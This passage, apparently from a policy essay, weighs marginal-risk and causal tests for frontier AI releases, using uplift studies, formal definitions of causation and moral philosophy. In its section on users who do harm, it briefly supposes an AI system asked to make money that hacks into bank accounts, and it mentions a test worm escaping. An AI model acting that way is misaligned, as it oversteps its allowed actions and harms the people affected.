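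The full model includes both complications. It covers 48 weeks and up to three flaws at once, and it penalizes the developer for each week of delay by a twentieth of the damage that a week's unhindered exploitation of one flaw would cause. Landolt and colleagues tried every length of early access and kept the one with the best overall result. They repeated this 150 times for each of four upgrades from one model to the next, drawing new capability rates each time to reflect disagreement among their simulated experts. Giving defenders the model first was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest figure for the upgrade to Mythos Preview.

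The 95% figure is not the probability that early access for defenders is the right policy, because the draws varied how good the AI models were but never allowed a rival to supply attackers early. The analysis also covers only one release cycle and assumes that defenders can see exactly how far the attackers have got. The best length of early access is uncertain too. The estimate of 24 weeks for Mythos Preview assumes two flaws, and with one flaw the median is 12 weeks.

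Commey's analysis accounts for attackers finding substitutes elsewhere, but it reduces all the steps of an attack or defence to a few waiting times. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases, giving defenders the model first in 31.3%, keeping it behind controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

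How quickly attackers found substitutes mattered less than the level of opportunistic misuse. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases in the quarter where substitution was slowest, and in 12.9% in the quarter where it was fastest. The share of cases where it was best rose from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse was lowest to 38.2% where it was highest. A developer that knows only how quickly attackers would find substitutes therefore lacks information about opportunistic misuse, which may matter more.

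Even these shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. Commey warns that the shares are not probabilities and that the published lags can't be used to tell how long any particular group would take to get and use a substitute. Both models also measure overall damage or welfare rather than the chance of a catastrophe, so a developer can't read its marginal risk directly from either. They are more useful for finding out which facts could change the developer's decision.

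### Uplift studies

The date a substitute arrives matters only if the model would help somebody do harm. Researchers test this with *uplift studies*. They give one group of people an AI model and another group something else, set both the same task, and measure the difference in results, which is called the uplift.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a study in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. The tasks were modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Only about four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the whole procedure.

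The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but even this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

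Only a far larger trial could settle the matter. If AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 9.2%, a 1.4-fold increase, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The study also tested novices using models from mid-2025, so it can't show what a trained team could do or what later models add.

The result of an uplift study also depends on what the control group receives. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, which shows how much AI in general has added. A developer deciding whether to release one more model needs to compare it with existing models, because those will remain available either way. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the internet, 5% with the best existing model and 5.5% with the new one. The new model adds 4.5 percentage points over the internet but only 0.5 over the best existing model.

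Even "existing models" is ambiguous. A closed model that refuses dangerous questions gives an attacker less help than an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has removed. If the comparison group gets only the closed model, the study will overstate what the new model adds for attackers who would have used the open one. Researchers can also compare the new model with the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2021. That comparison doesn't measure the effect of a single release, but it can capture the combined effect of many.

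### When every step looks small

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 warned that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate over repeated releases. This can happen without any developer dividing a large step into small ones. Even if each developer honestly compares its model with what is already available, the model becomes part of the next developer's baseline once it is released.

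Suppose a novice attacker has a 1% chance of success with the internet alone, and each new model adds half a percentage point:

| Model | Attacker's chance of success | Increase over previous model | Increase over internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 4th | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 5th | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10th | 6.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

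A rule that allowed any increase of up to one point over existing models would permit all ten releases, although together they make the attacker six times as likely to succeed.

A strict preventive test would stop every one of them if each release really raised the risk of catastrophe, because it permits no increase at all. But a developer would have to detect the increase first. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the ninth model and the tenth, an uplift study would need about 34,000 people in each group. Smaller studies would probably find no significant difference at each step, and developers might take that as evidence that there was none. Comparing the tenth model with the internet alone would take only about 200 people in each group. (Developers can also reach the same total if each expects the others to release anyway, a problem that arises when all of them use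 the preventive test.)

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. A limit of two points over the internet alone would permit the first four models and stop the fifth. It would also make the accumulated increase much easier to measure. But it holds the fifth developer responsible for what the first four added. Withholding the fifth model would prevent only half a point of the 2.5-point increase, and a careful developer could exceed the limit even if its release would displace something worse. The comparison also gets harder to run over time, because search engines now answer questions with AI and researchers can't easily give people the internet of 2021.

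Another remedy is a fixed ceiling on the total risk, whatever its source. With a ceiling of 3%, the fifth model would again be the first to fail. The two remedies give different results when something other than AI changes. If cheaper laboratory equipment added a percentage point to everyone's chance of success, the ceiling would stop the third model, while the fixed baseline would still allow four, because the attacker using only the internet would also have a better chance. If DNA sellers halved everyone's chance of success by screening orders better, the ceiling would allow all ten models and the fixed baseline only eight. The ceiling therefore takes better defences into account and is the better guide to how much danger people face.

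But a single developer cannot confidently measure the total risk or keep others from raising it. Once its rivals have pushed the total above the ceiling, the rule forbids every release, even one that would lower the total from 6% to 5.8%. An exception for releases that lower the risk would avoid this, but the developer would then have to make an uncertain estimate of what would happen if it withheld its model. A ceiling is therefore more useful to a regulator that can stop every developer at once than to a company that controls only its own releases.

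## How the causal test works

The causal test requires a definition of "cause", and the most familiar one fails when several developers could do the same harm.

### The but-for test

Lawyers traditionally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the driver caused the injury because the cyclist would have been unhurt if the driver had stopped.

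*Causes and Explanations* (2013) describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone is enough to burn down the forest. If one arsonist had not dropped a match, the forest would still have burned down, so neither arsonist counts as a cause under the but-for test. Similarly, if two attackers used models from two different companies to release equally deadly viruses on the same day, each company could truthfully say that the catastrophe would have happened without its model.

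The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, like the arsonists', and also in cases of preemption. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw therefore didn't cause the bottle to shatter, even though her rock broke it. The same problem arises when a developer causes a catastrophe that a rival three months behind would otherwise have caused.

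Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for test works only when there is no overdetermination, a term they use broadly enough to include preemption. They also think people often confuse the test with the question of whether a defendant should be liable for an injury that would almost certainly have happened anyway. In their account, that question comes up only after we have established that the defendant caused the injury, and it concerns injuries that some "non-responsible" condition would have produced, such as a flood that was about to destroy the same house. A careless rival developer is not much like that kind of condition. So even if "somebody else would have done it" sometimes reduces what a developer owes, it doesn't show that the developer's model was not a cause.

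### The NESS test

Richard Wright developed an alternative in the 1980s from earlier work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, which gives the test its name, NESS. To apply it to one of the arsonists, we go through three steps:

1. List some conditions that were actually present, such as his match, the dry wood and the oxygen in the air.
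2. Check that these conditions were together enough to burn down the forest.
3. Remove his match from the list and check that the remaining conditions were not enough.

One arsonist's match passes the test because dry wood and oxygen don't burn by themselves. The other arsonist's match was also present, but we can leave it off the list of conditions. The same steps work for the other match, so both arsonists caused the fire. Likewise, two developers whose models each led to the same catastrophe would both have caused it.

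Preemption is harder for the test to handle. Billy's accurate throw and a fragile bottle also look like a sufficient set, which would make Billy a cause of the shattering. The test depends on the word "sufficient" but does not define it, as *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) points out. Wright's answer, quoted in Beckers's *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), is that a set is sufficient only if it satisfies every condition in the "if" part of a causal law. One such law is that a rock breaks a bottle if it hits the bottle while the bottle is intact. The bottle was already broken when Billy's rock arrived, so his set was incomplete.

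Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, object that this answer may be circular, because it explains causation with a special kind of sufficiency that we can understand only if we already know what causation is. This problem is serious for a philosopher who wants to say what causation consists of, but it matters less to a developer, who already has a fair idea of how an attacker would get from a model to a weapon and only needs to know which companies to count as causes.

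Their other objection, which is more troublesome here, is that the NESS test assumes a deterministic world, in which a complete set of conditions guarantees the result. But an AI model may only raise an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 10%. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, suggests a way around this. We treat all the unknown background facts, such as the attacker's skill and luck, as settled in each possible situation, so that the attack either succeeds or fails there. We then apply the definition of cause within each situation and assign probabilities to the situations. This gives the probability that the model is a cause, which a developer needs before a release.

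In *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton* (2023), Wright says that courts, including the highest courts in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, increasingly use the NESS analysis. He is its main advocate, so his view of its success may be generous.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have a more formal method. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that show how each variable depends on the others. Suppose that attackers want to cause a catastrophe and will use developer A's model if it is available, and otherwise developer B's. The equations are

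attackers use A's model = A releases

attackers use B's model = B releases, and attackers do not use A's model

catastrophe = attackers use A's model or attackers use B's model

Both developers release their models, and the attackers use A's to cause the catastrophe. Under the but-for test, A is not causally responsible, because if A had withheld its model, the attackers would have used B's instead.

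Under Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, we still consider what would have happened without A's release, but we can hold other facts fixed as they actually were. One such fact is that the attackers did not use B's model. If we hold that fixed and remove A's release, no catastrophe happens, so A's release was a cause. B's release was not a cause, because the attackers used A's model, and removing B's release makes no difference whichever facts we hold fixed.

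The earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, give the same answers by a different method. They also let us imagine changes to other facts, such as B never having released its model. In that case, the catastrophe depends on A. An additional condition keeps B from counting as a cause by the same argument.

The versions give different results in cases of overdetermination. Suppose the attackers use both models at the same time and either would have been enough. Under the earlier versions, each release is a cause, because we may suppose that the other did not happen. The 2015 version does not allow this, because both models were in fact used. The catastrophe would have been prevented only if neither model had been released, so the two releases together are the cause and each is *part* of a cause.

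The causal test should count a developer that is only part of a cause. If every company could excuse itself as only part of a cause, nobody would have caused the catastrophe, which is the same mistake as in the but-for test. Halpern also says that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his later version.

The choice of variables is a bigger worry, because it can change who counts as a cause. If the equations for Suzy and Billy include only who threw, the two children are interchangeable, and we get the right answer only after adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. In a more surprising example from Halpern, lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn a forest. If we add a variable for "there was a match and no lightning" and let the fire depend on that variable or on lightning, the lightning becomes a cause and the match isn't even part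 of a cause. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because the variables reflect what we want to know, here only whether lightning was involved.

A developer that chose the variables for the causal test after a disaster could write equations that focus on its rival's involvement and find itself innocent. A sensible precaution is to settle the variables before release and to include, for each developer, one for its system and another for whether that system did the damage.

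All three versions count every but-for cause as a cause. Beckers argues that the NESS test does too when it is properly formalized. The repairs therefore only add causes, so a developer whose conduct is a but-for cause of the harm can't clear itself by appealing to a more sophisticated definition.

### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions give a yes or no answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted to distinguish an 11–0 election win from a 6–5 win. Everyone who voted for the winner was a cause of the victory in both elections, but a single voter could have changed the result only in the 6–5 election.

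They define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. In the 6–5 election nothing else has to change, so k is zero and each of the six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. Something that is not a cause at all has a degree of zero.

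Suppose three developers' systems cause the same catastrophe at the same time, and any one of them would have been enough. The catastrophe would depend on one developer only if the other two had withheld their systems. So k is two, and each developer's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

The degrees do not have to add up to one. They do for the three developers, but in the 6–5 election they add up to six. Other formulas are also reasonable. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly" naive and mentions halving the degree with each change needed, which would give the three developers 1/4 each. He also considers giving some causes more weight than others. There is some evidence that people judge responsibility roughly in line with the original formula, though later research suggests that they also consider how many ways a cause could become decisive.

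In cases of preemption, the degree of responsibility depends on which alternatives we allow. Suzy's degree is 1 if we may suppose that Billy threw and missed. If we insist that he never misses, we have to suppose instead that he didn't throw. That counts as one change, so her degree falls to 1/2. For the same reason, a developer with one rival close behind could have a degree of either 1 or 1/2.

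Degrees of responsibility are useful for comparing causes after a disaster, but they are a poor guide to whether to release a model. If a developer has nine equally reckless rivals and all ten systems do the damage at once, its degree of responsibility is only 1/10, even though it has behaved no better than it would have alone. This gives some weight to the excuse that others were doing the same, an excuse the causal test is supposed to exclude. A better guide is how likely the developer is to be a cause at all.

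### Using the test before any harm

Chockler and Halpern also define a measure for someone who has not yet acted. They call it the "degree of blame", and it is the degree of responsibility the person should expect to have. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have zero. Before they fire, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

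Own-cause probability is closely related to degree of blame, but it is not reduced when a developer shares responsibility for the harm. In an example from Halpern, an arsonist thinks three situations are equally likely: his match plays no part in the fire, the forest burns only because there is both a match and lightning, or either alone would have been enough. The probability that he is a cause is 2/3, because he is one in the last two situations. His degree of blame is lower, at 1/2, because his degree of responsibility in the last situation is only 1/2.

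Both measures depend on what the person believes, which could reward ignorance. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure sees no chance of causing a death by prescribing it. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer would ask what the doctor *should* have known. The same standard seems right for developers. Otherwise, a company could lower its own-cause probability by not testing its model for dangerous capabilities.

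In the three-developer example, each developer is first to the dangerous level about 33.07% of the time, and its system is unsafe in 90% of those cases. Its own-cause probability is therefore

(0.992 ÷ 3) × 0.9 = 29.76%

Each developer's own-cause probability is about ten times its marginal risk of 2.88 percentage points. The three own-cause probabilities add up to the total risk of 89.28%, because exactly one developer's system causes each catastrophe. The three marginal risks add up to only 8.64 percentage points.

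To see where the difference comes from, we can ask what would have happened in each case if the third developer had dropped out. We also assume that whether one system is safe is independent of whether the next one is. If the third developer would have been first, the next in line would have taken its place. The table shows the results for a developer as careless as its rivals, with a 90% failure rate, and for the careful developer, with a 70% failure rate.

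| If the third developer takes part | Careless | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Its system causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened | 5.57% | 4.33% |
| Its system causes a catastrophe that a rival's system would otherwise have caused | 24.19% | 18.82% |
| **Own-cause probability** (sum of the two rows above) | 29.76% | 23.15% |
| Its system prevents a catastrophe that a rival's system would have caused | 2.69% | 8.06% |
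| **Marginal risk** (first row minus fourth row) | +2.88 points | −3.73 points |

Most of the catastrophes that either developer causes are ones that a rival would otherwise have caused. The causal test counts these catastrophes, but the preventive test ignores them. Only the preventive test gives the developer credit for catastrophes it prevents. The careful developer has an 8.06% chance of preventing a catastrophe and only a 4.33% chance of causing one that would not otherwise have happened, so it passes the preventive test even though it has nearly a one-in-four chance of causing the end of humanity.

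The table also shows that the preventive test differs from the but-for test applied in advance. Even the careful developer has a 4.33% chance of causing a catastrophe that would not have happened without that developer. The preventive test offsets this chance against the chance that the developer prevents a catastrophe. This is impossible after the event, because only one outcome has occurred.

### When the two tests disagree

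Suppose ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. One developer's safe system does not protect people from the other nine. The probability that none of the ten causes a catastrophe is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, so the total risk is about 9.56%. If one developer withholds its system, the total falls to about 8.65%. Its marginal risk is therefore about 0.91 percentage points.

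This developer's own-cause probability is about 1%, or 0.96% if only the first catastrophe counts. Its marginal risk is nearly as high, at 0.91 percentage points, because when it causes a catastrophe, there is a 91% chance that nobody else would have. The developer therefore can't reasonably claim that somebody else would have done it anyway. If a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe is too high, a marginal risk of 0.91 points is unlikely to look acceptable.

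Having ten developers is therefore not enough to separate the tests. If each ran a 30% risk instead, somebody would almost certainly cause the catastrophe. The own-cause probability of each would be about 9.7%, if only the first catastrophe counts, and its marginal risk only about 1.2 points. The general rule for independent risks is

marginal risk = the developer's own risk × the probability that no rival would cause the catastrophe

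When rivals are very likely to cause the catastrophe, the last factor is close to zero and the tests move apart.

The two tests can also give different results when the total risk is small. Suppose that all ten developers use the same training method, which has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If it does, whichever system comes first causes the catastrophe. Each developer then has an own-cause probability of 0.1% but a marginal risk of zero, because if one developer withdrew, another would cause the catastrophe instead. Developers do use similar methods, so treating their risks as independent may exaggerate how closely the tests agree.

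| Situation | Own-cause probability | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers, each 80% likely to reach the dangerous level, 90% of systems unsafe | 29.76% | 2.88 points |
| Ten developers, independent risks of 1% | About 1% | 0.91 points |
| Ten developers, independent risks of 30% | 9.7% | 1.2 points |
| Ten developers, one shared 1% risk | 0.1% | None |

Whether the tests agree also depends on whether the catastrophe can happen more than once. Human extinction can happen only once, so the first system to cause it preempts all the others. But if two terrorist groups each use a different company's model to make a pandemic virus, the second attack kills people who survived the first, and withholding either model would save lives. The tests then agree even if the risk is high. If a single group would use whichever model it could get, the other model would only be a backup for the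 same attack, and the tests would disagree again.

The distinction between the tests therefore matters most when, if a developer had not caused the harm, someone else probably would have soon afterwards. This can happen when rivals are just behind the developer, when the whole industry shares a flaw, or when attackers can easily switch models.

### Users who choose to do harm

In many of the disasters that developers fear, someone other than the developer makes the final decision. Traditional legal thinking gives that decision great importance. In an example Halpern takes from Hart and Honoré, Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Anne's spill is a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but the law does not treat Anne as a cause if he acted maliciously.

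If the causal test followed this rule, a developer would almost never be causally responsible for a terrorist attack that used its model. Only accidents and harm caused by AI systems acting on their own would count. This would be strange, because many safeguards exist mainly to stop malicious users.

American courts have moved away from such a strict rule. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that they now tend to treat misuse by a third party as ruling out liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies will find it difficult to argue that they could not have foreseen such misuse, since several have publicly warned about it. Courts may still disagree, however. Some have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought the lawsuits would be bad for society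 or hard for courts to manage.

Those are reasons for not making a gun manufacturer pay, but they don't show that the gun played no part in the shooting. Wright and Puppe draw the same distinction in general, treating an unexpected intervention as a limit on legal responsibility for consequences that the defendant did cause. Since the causal test is about causing the catastrophe, it should count foreseeable misuse. We can consider the attacker's share of the blame separately.

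Sometimes an AI system does harm that no human chose. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI system to make money, after which the system hacks into bank accounts. Under the causal test, the system's own choice does not seem to separate the developer from the theft in the way that Bob's malice separates Anne from the fire, because an AI system going rogue is one of the main dangers a developer is supposed to prevent. Ramakrishnan takes a similar approach to tort law in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. When a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, he would let the victim's case go to a jury even without further evidence that the developer was careless.

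In practice, it may be impossible to tell whose model was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that somebody whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which system. This makes the causal test harder to enforce after the event, but it doesn't change the developer's chance of being a cause.

### Stolen weights and hurried rivals

If thieves steal a model's weights and use them in an attack, the developer's system does the damage even though the developer withheld it. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a similar case without theft, in which they think a company could be liable although it has released nothing. The company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and spreads to millions of machines.

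A developer that wants to know how much releasing a model would raise its chance of causing a catastrophe should also estimate that chance if it withholds the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if released and a 2% chance, mainly from theft, if withheld. Release adds only three percentage points, and the other two come from having built and kept the model. The comparison still ignores what rivals' systems would do, so it is still the causal test rather than the preventive test. Withholding may not be enough for a developer determined not to cause a catastrophe. Such a developer might have to delete the model or not build it at all.

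A release can also do harm through a rival's system. For example, a rival might skip its safety tests to catch up and then cause a catastrophe that the tests would have prevented. Without the release, the catastrophe would not have happened, so every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition counts the release as a cause.

Wright and Puppe describe a superseding cause as one that is "highly unexpected". A company's decision to hurry to keep up with its competitors is free but not unexpected, so it does not fit that description. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken other companies' incentives to be careful. On this view, a developer that provokes its rivals fails the causal test even if its own system never hurts anyone.

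Own-cause probability leaves out a developer's influence on its rivals, so it is a minimum. For the careful developer in the three-developer example, it is 23.15%. If that developer's presence makes its rivals hurry, so that their failure rate rises from 90% to 95.6%, the rivals cause catastrophes in about another 3.7% of cases. The careful developer's chance of being a cause in the wider sense is then nearly 27%.

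### Failing to prevent a catastrophe

Broadening the definition of a cause raises a problem with omissions. If the careful developer drops out, there is an 8.06% chance that a rival will cause a catastrophe that would not have happened had the careful developer taken part. "A withholds" and "A releases" appear in the equations in the same way, so the equations provide no basis for counting only one of them as a cause.

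Suppose we accept this and ask the careful developer to choose whichever option is less likely to make it a but-for cause. That probability is 4.33% if it takes part and 8.06% if it drops out, so it should take part. The difference of 3.73 percentage points equals the amount by which taking part lowers the total risk, because marginal risk is always the probability that release adds a catastrophe minus the probability that release prevents one.

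If failing to prevent a catastrophe counts in full as causing it, the causal test leads to the same decision as the preventive test, even when we include catastrophes that would have happened either way. If the developer takes part, there is a 23.15% chance that its system causes a catastrophe. If it drops out, there is a 26.88% chance that a rival takes its place at the front and causes one. If we count all of that risk against dropping out, the difference is again 3.73 percentage points. The causal test is therefore separate from the preventive test only if there is a defensible line between acts and omissions.

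We ordinarily distinguish people who cause a harm by failing to act from people who merely could have prevented it, and the distinction depends on what we expect of them. Halpern discusses a sick patient, Billy, in a hospital with 100 doctors. None of them treats him, and he stays ill. We say that the doctor assigned to Billy caused this by not treating him, though any of the other 99 could also have helped. Halpern explains the difference by what is normal, which includes what usually happens, moral rules and agreed conventions. An assigned doctor normally treats the patient, so we single out that doctor's failure as a cause.

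This works for hospitals because everyone agrees on who is responsible for which patient. But nobody has assigned AI developers to protect the world from one another's systems. People who disagree about whether a careful developer has a duty to displace careless ones will also disagree about whether its withdrawal is a cause of what follows. The causal test can't settle this, because its result depends on whether the duty exists. Halpern also admits that ideas of normality give the person building the model a lot of freedom, since a suitable ranking of what is normal lets one reject any causal claim.

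A more stable line would depend on whose system does the damage. The developer would count as a cause if its own system plays a part in producing the catastrophe, but not merely because it failed to stop somebody else's system. Leaving out a safeguard would still count when the developer's own model then does harm. Negligence law works in a similar way. In one of van der Merwe and colleagues' examples, a company releases a model without reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to make a computer worm. The company's failure concerns its own product, so nobody needs to decide whether it had a general duty to prevent cybercrime.

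The rule needs some exceptions. It doesn't cover a developer that provokes a rival into skipping tests, so anyone who thinks provocation is a kind of causing will have to add it. The rule is also difficult to apply when a developer suddenly cuts off a model that hospitals rely on to protect their computers, and attackers then use a rival's model to get in. The developer's system has done no damage, but the developer has removed a protection that was already in place. This seems closer to taking away a fire extinguisher than to never having supplied one, and it would be reasonable to count it as an act.

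Even with these exceptions, the rule lets a developer keep a safe model to itself while a careless rival causes a disaster that the model would have prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether causing harm is morally worse than allowing it.

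## Whether reducing a risk can justify being its cause

In the three-developer example, the careful developer lowers the risk of catastrophe from 86.4% to about 82.7% by taking part, but it then has about a 23% chance of causing the catastrophe itself. If allowing a catastrophe is as bad as causing one, the developer should take part. If causing one is worse, we need to know how much worse, and whether the developer may take this risk without asking the people it might kill.

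### What staying out would cost other people

If the careful developer takes part, each of the roughly eight billion people alive is 3.7 percentage points less likely to die, which saves about 300 million lives in expectation. Such calculations are controversial when they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but is reluctant to condemn a release on that ground alone. The probabilities in the hard case are far from tiny, so this worry is no reason to ignore the 300 million.

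A developer that declines to build a dangerous AI system avoids causing deaths itself, but this doesn't help anyone killed by a rival's system. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", discusses a scientist who works on chemical weapons because somebody else would do the job if he didn't. If refusing the job would make things worse overall, a strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would say that a scientist who refuses is putting his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare.

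Glover calls the opposing view the Solzhenitsyn principle. Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. A developer following this principle would accept that a catastrophe may happen, but would refuse to let its own system cause it. Glover thinks this attitude can become possessive, and retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

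But Glover does not think that "somebody else will do it" is a good general excuse. It could cover almost any crime, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, or would have been willing to guard a gas chamber. So he looks for less obvious effects of taking the job. A scientist who refuses on principle may make weapons research slightly less respectable, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive his colleagues for years, which may damage his honesty elsewhere. These effects usually count against the job, but Glover admits that they will not always outweigh the benefits of taking it. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do more good by accepting.

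A leading AI company has more influence than an obscure scientist, so its refusal to take part might have larger effects. The preventive test already includes these effects, but we still need to decide what the company should do if taking part is still safer overall.

### George and Jim

The philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known attack on purely consequentialist answers to such cases in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He describes George, an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly.

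In Williams's other case, Jim arrives by accident in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim kills one. If Jim refuses, a soldier will kill all twenty. The prisoners and the other villagers beg Jim to accept.

Williams says that a utilitarian will tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and will find both answers obvious. He expects many people to doubt that the answer about George could be right. Even those who decide that Jim should shoot may doubt that the answer is obvious.

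George resembles the careful developer because both would replace somebody more dangerous. *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (Schummer, 2018) concludes that such research is wrong under both utilitarianism and deontology, which holds that some actions are wrong even when they have the best results. This still leaves George's question open, because work that does great harm overall may do less when a reluctant worker replaces a keen one. Similarly, someone who thinks that building dangerous AI is wrong in general may still have to decide whether a careful developer makes things better by joining in.

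Williams objects to the idea that we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. If Jim refuses, twenty people die because Pedro kills them, and Jim has not made Pedro shoot. Treating Pedro as a mere channel through which Jim affects the world ignores Pedro's own intentions. Similarly, a careful developer that withdraws does not make its rivals build unsafe systems.

This is a good reason not to describe a catastrophe caused by a rival as the careful developer's doing, but it doesn't show that the developer may ignore the catastrophe. Williams accepts that if Jim refused, he would be responsible in some sense for the deaths and couldn't say they were none of his business. Williams also doubts that a simple distinction between action and inaction can settle such cases, because the distinction is unclear and often hard to maintain when a lot depends on it.

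Williams relies more on integrity. He argues that Jim's reluctance expresses a belief that shooting the prisoner would be wrong, though a critic may call it self-indulgent squeamishness. If Jim treats it as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's lives, he has already adopted the utilitarian view. Someone who regarded all his moral feelings that way would lose his sense of who he was.

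Glover answers that people often discount some of their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by animal experiments may consider the medical value of the research and decide that the first reaction was excessive. An atheist brought up to attend church may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday morning and rightly ignore the feeling. Glover would admire a Jim who could not bring himself to shoot, though he would think the decision mistaken. He has less sympathy for a Jim who had read Williams and decided to preserve his integrity rather than save nineteen lives.

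Integrity gives an individual employee a better reason to refuse than it gives a company. An engineer who could not live with having helped to build a catastrophic system has a serious reason to resign, but a company has no moral feelings to protect. Williams remarks that the prisoners rightly have no interest in Jim's integrity. The people at risk from AI are in the prisoners' position. They are at risk whether or not the careful developer takes part, and they have no reason to accept a higher chance of death so that its staff can feel innocent.

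The engineer also has to consider complicity, which means contributing to wrongs that other people direct. If George takes the job, he contributes to the laboratory's weapons even if he slows them down, but he can say that he never decided to build them. A careful AI company can't say that about its own system. The company would be complicit in a rival's wrongdoing only if it helped the rival, for example by publishing a method that the rival then used carelessly.

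### How much worse it is to cause a catastrophe

Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it without thinking that it is *infinitely* worse. We can find out how strong this preference must be to change the answer. Suppose that a catastrophe caused by the developer's own system counts *w* times as heavily as one caused by a rival. If the careful developer takes part, its own system contributes 23.15 points of risk and its rivals' systems contribute 59.52. If it drops out, its rivals contribute the full 86.4 points. The two options are equally bad when

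(23.15 × w) + 59.52 = 86.4

which gives w ≈ 1.16. So anyone who thinks that causing a catastrophe is even 20% worse than leaving a rival to cause it should want the careful developer to drop out.

In Jim's case, the same calculation compares one killing by Jim with twenty by Pedro, so Jim should refuse only if a killing by him counts more than twenty times as heavily as one by Pedro. One can therefore consistently think that Jim should shoot and that the careful developer should stay out, because Jim prevents nearly all the killing, while the developer mostly replaces its rivals' catastrophes with its own.

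This count includes the 18.82 points in which a rival would have caused the catastrophe anyway. If we apply the extra weight only to the other 4.33 points and compare them with the 8.06 points in which the developer prevents a catastrophe, the break-even value rises to about 1.86 (8.06 ÷ 4.33).

Which count is better depends on why causing harm is worse. If it is worse because of what the victim loses, the narrower count makes sense, because the victims of those 18.82 points would soon have died anyway. Glover uses a similar point against the Solzhenitsyn principle, which implies that Jim would do something much worse by shooting a man than by refusing in the knowledge that a soldier would shoot the same man. Glover is sceptical of that difference. But killing someone whom a second murderer is about to shoot is still murder, so the wrong can't lie only in what the victim loses. Some of it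 seems to lie in what the killer does to the victim.

Because the victims are the same either way, one familiar objection does not apply. Most of us think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five others. A natural explanation is that the surgeon would be using one person to benefit others. Nobody is in the healthy patient's position in the hard case, because everyone runs the same risk and has a better chance of survival if the careful developer takes part.

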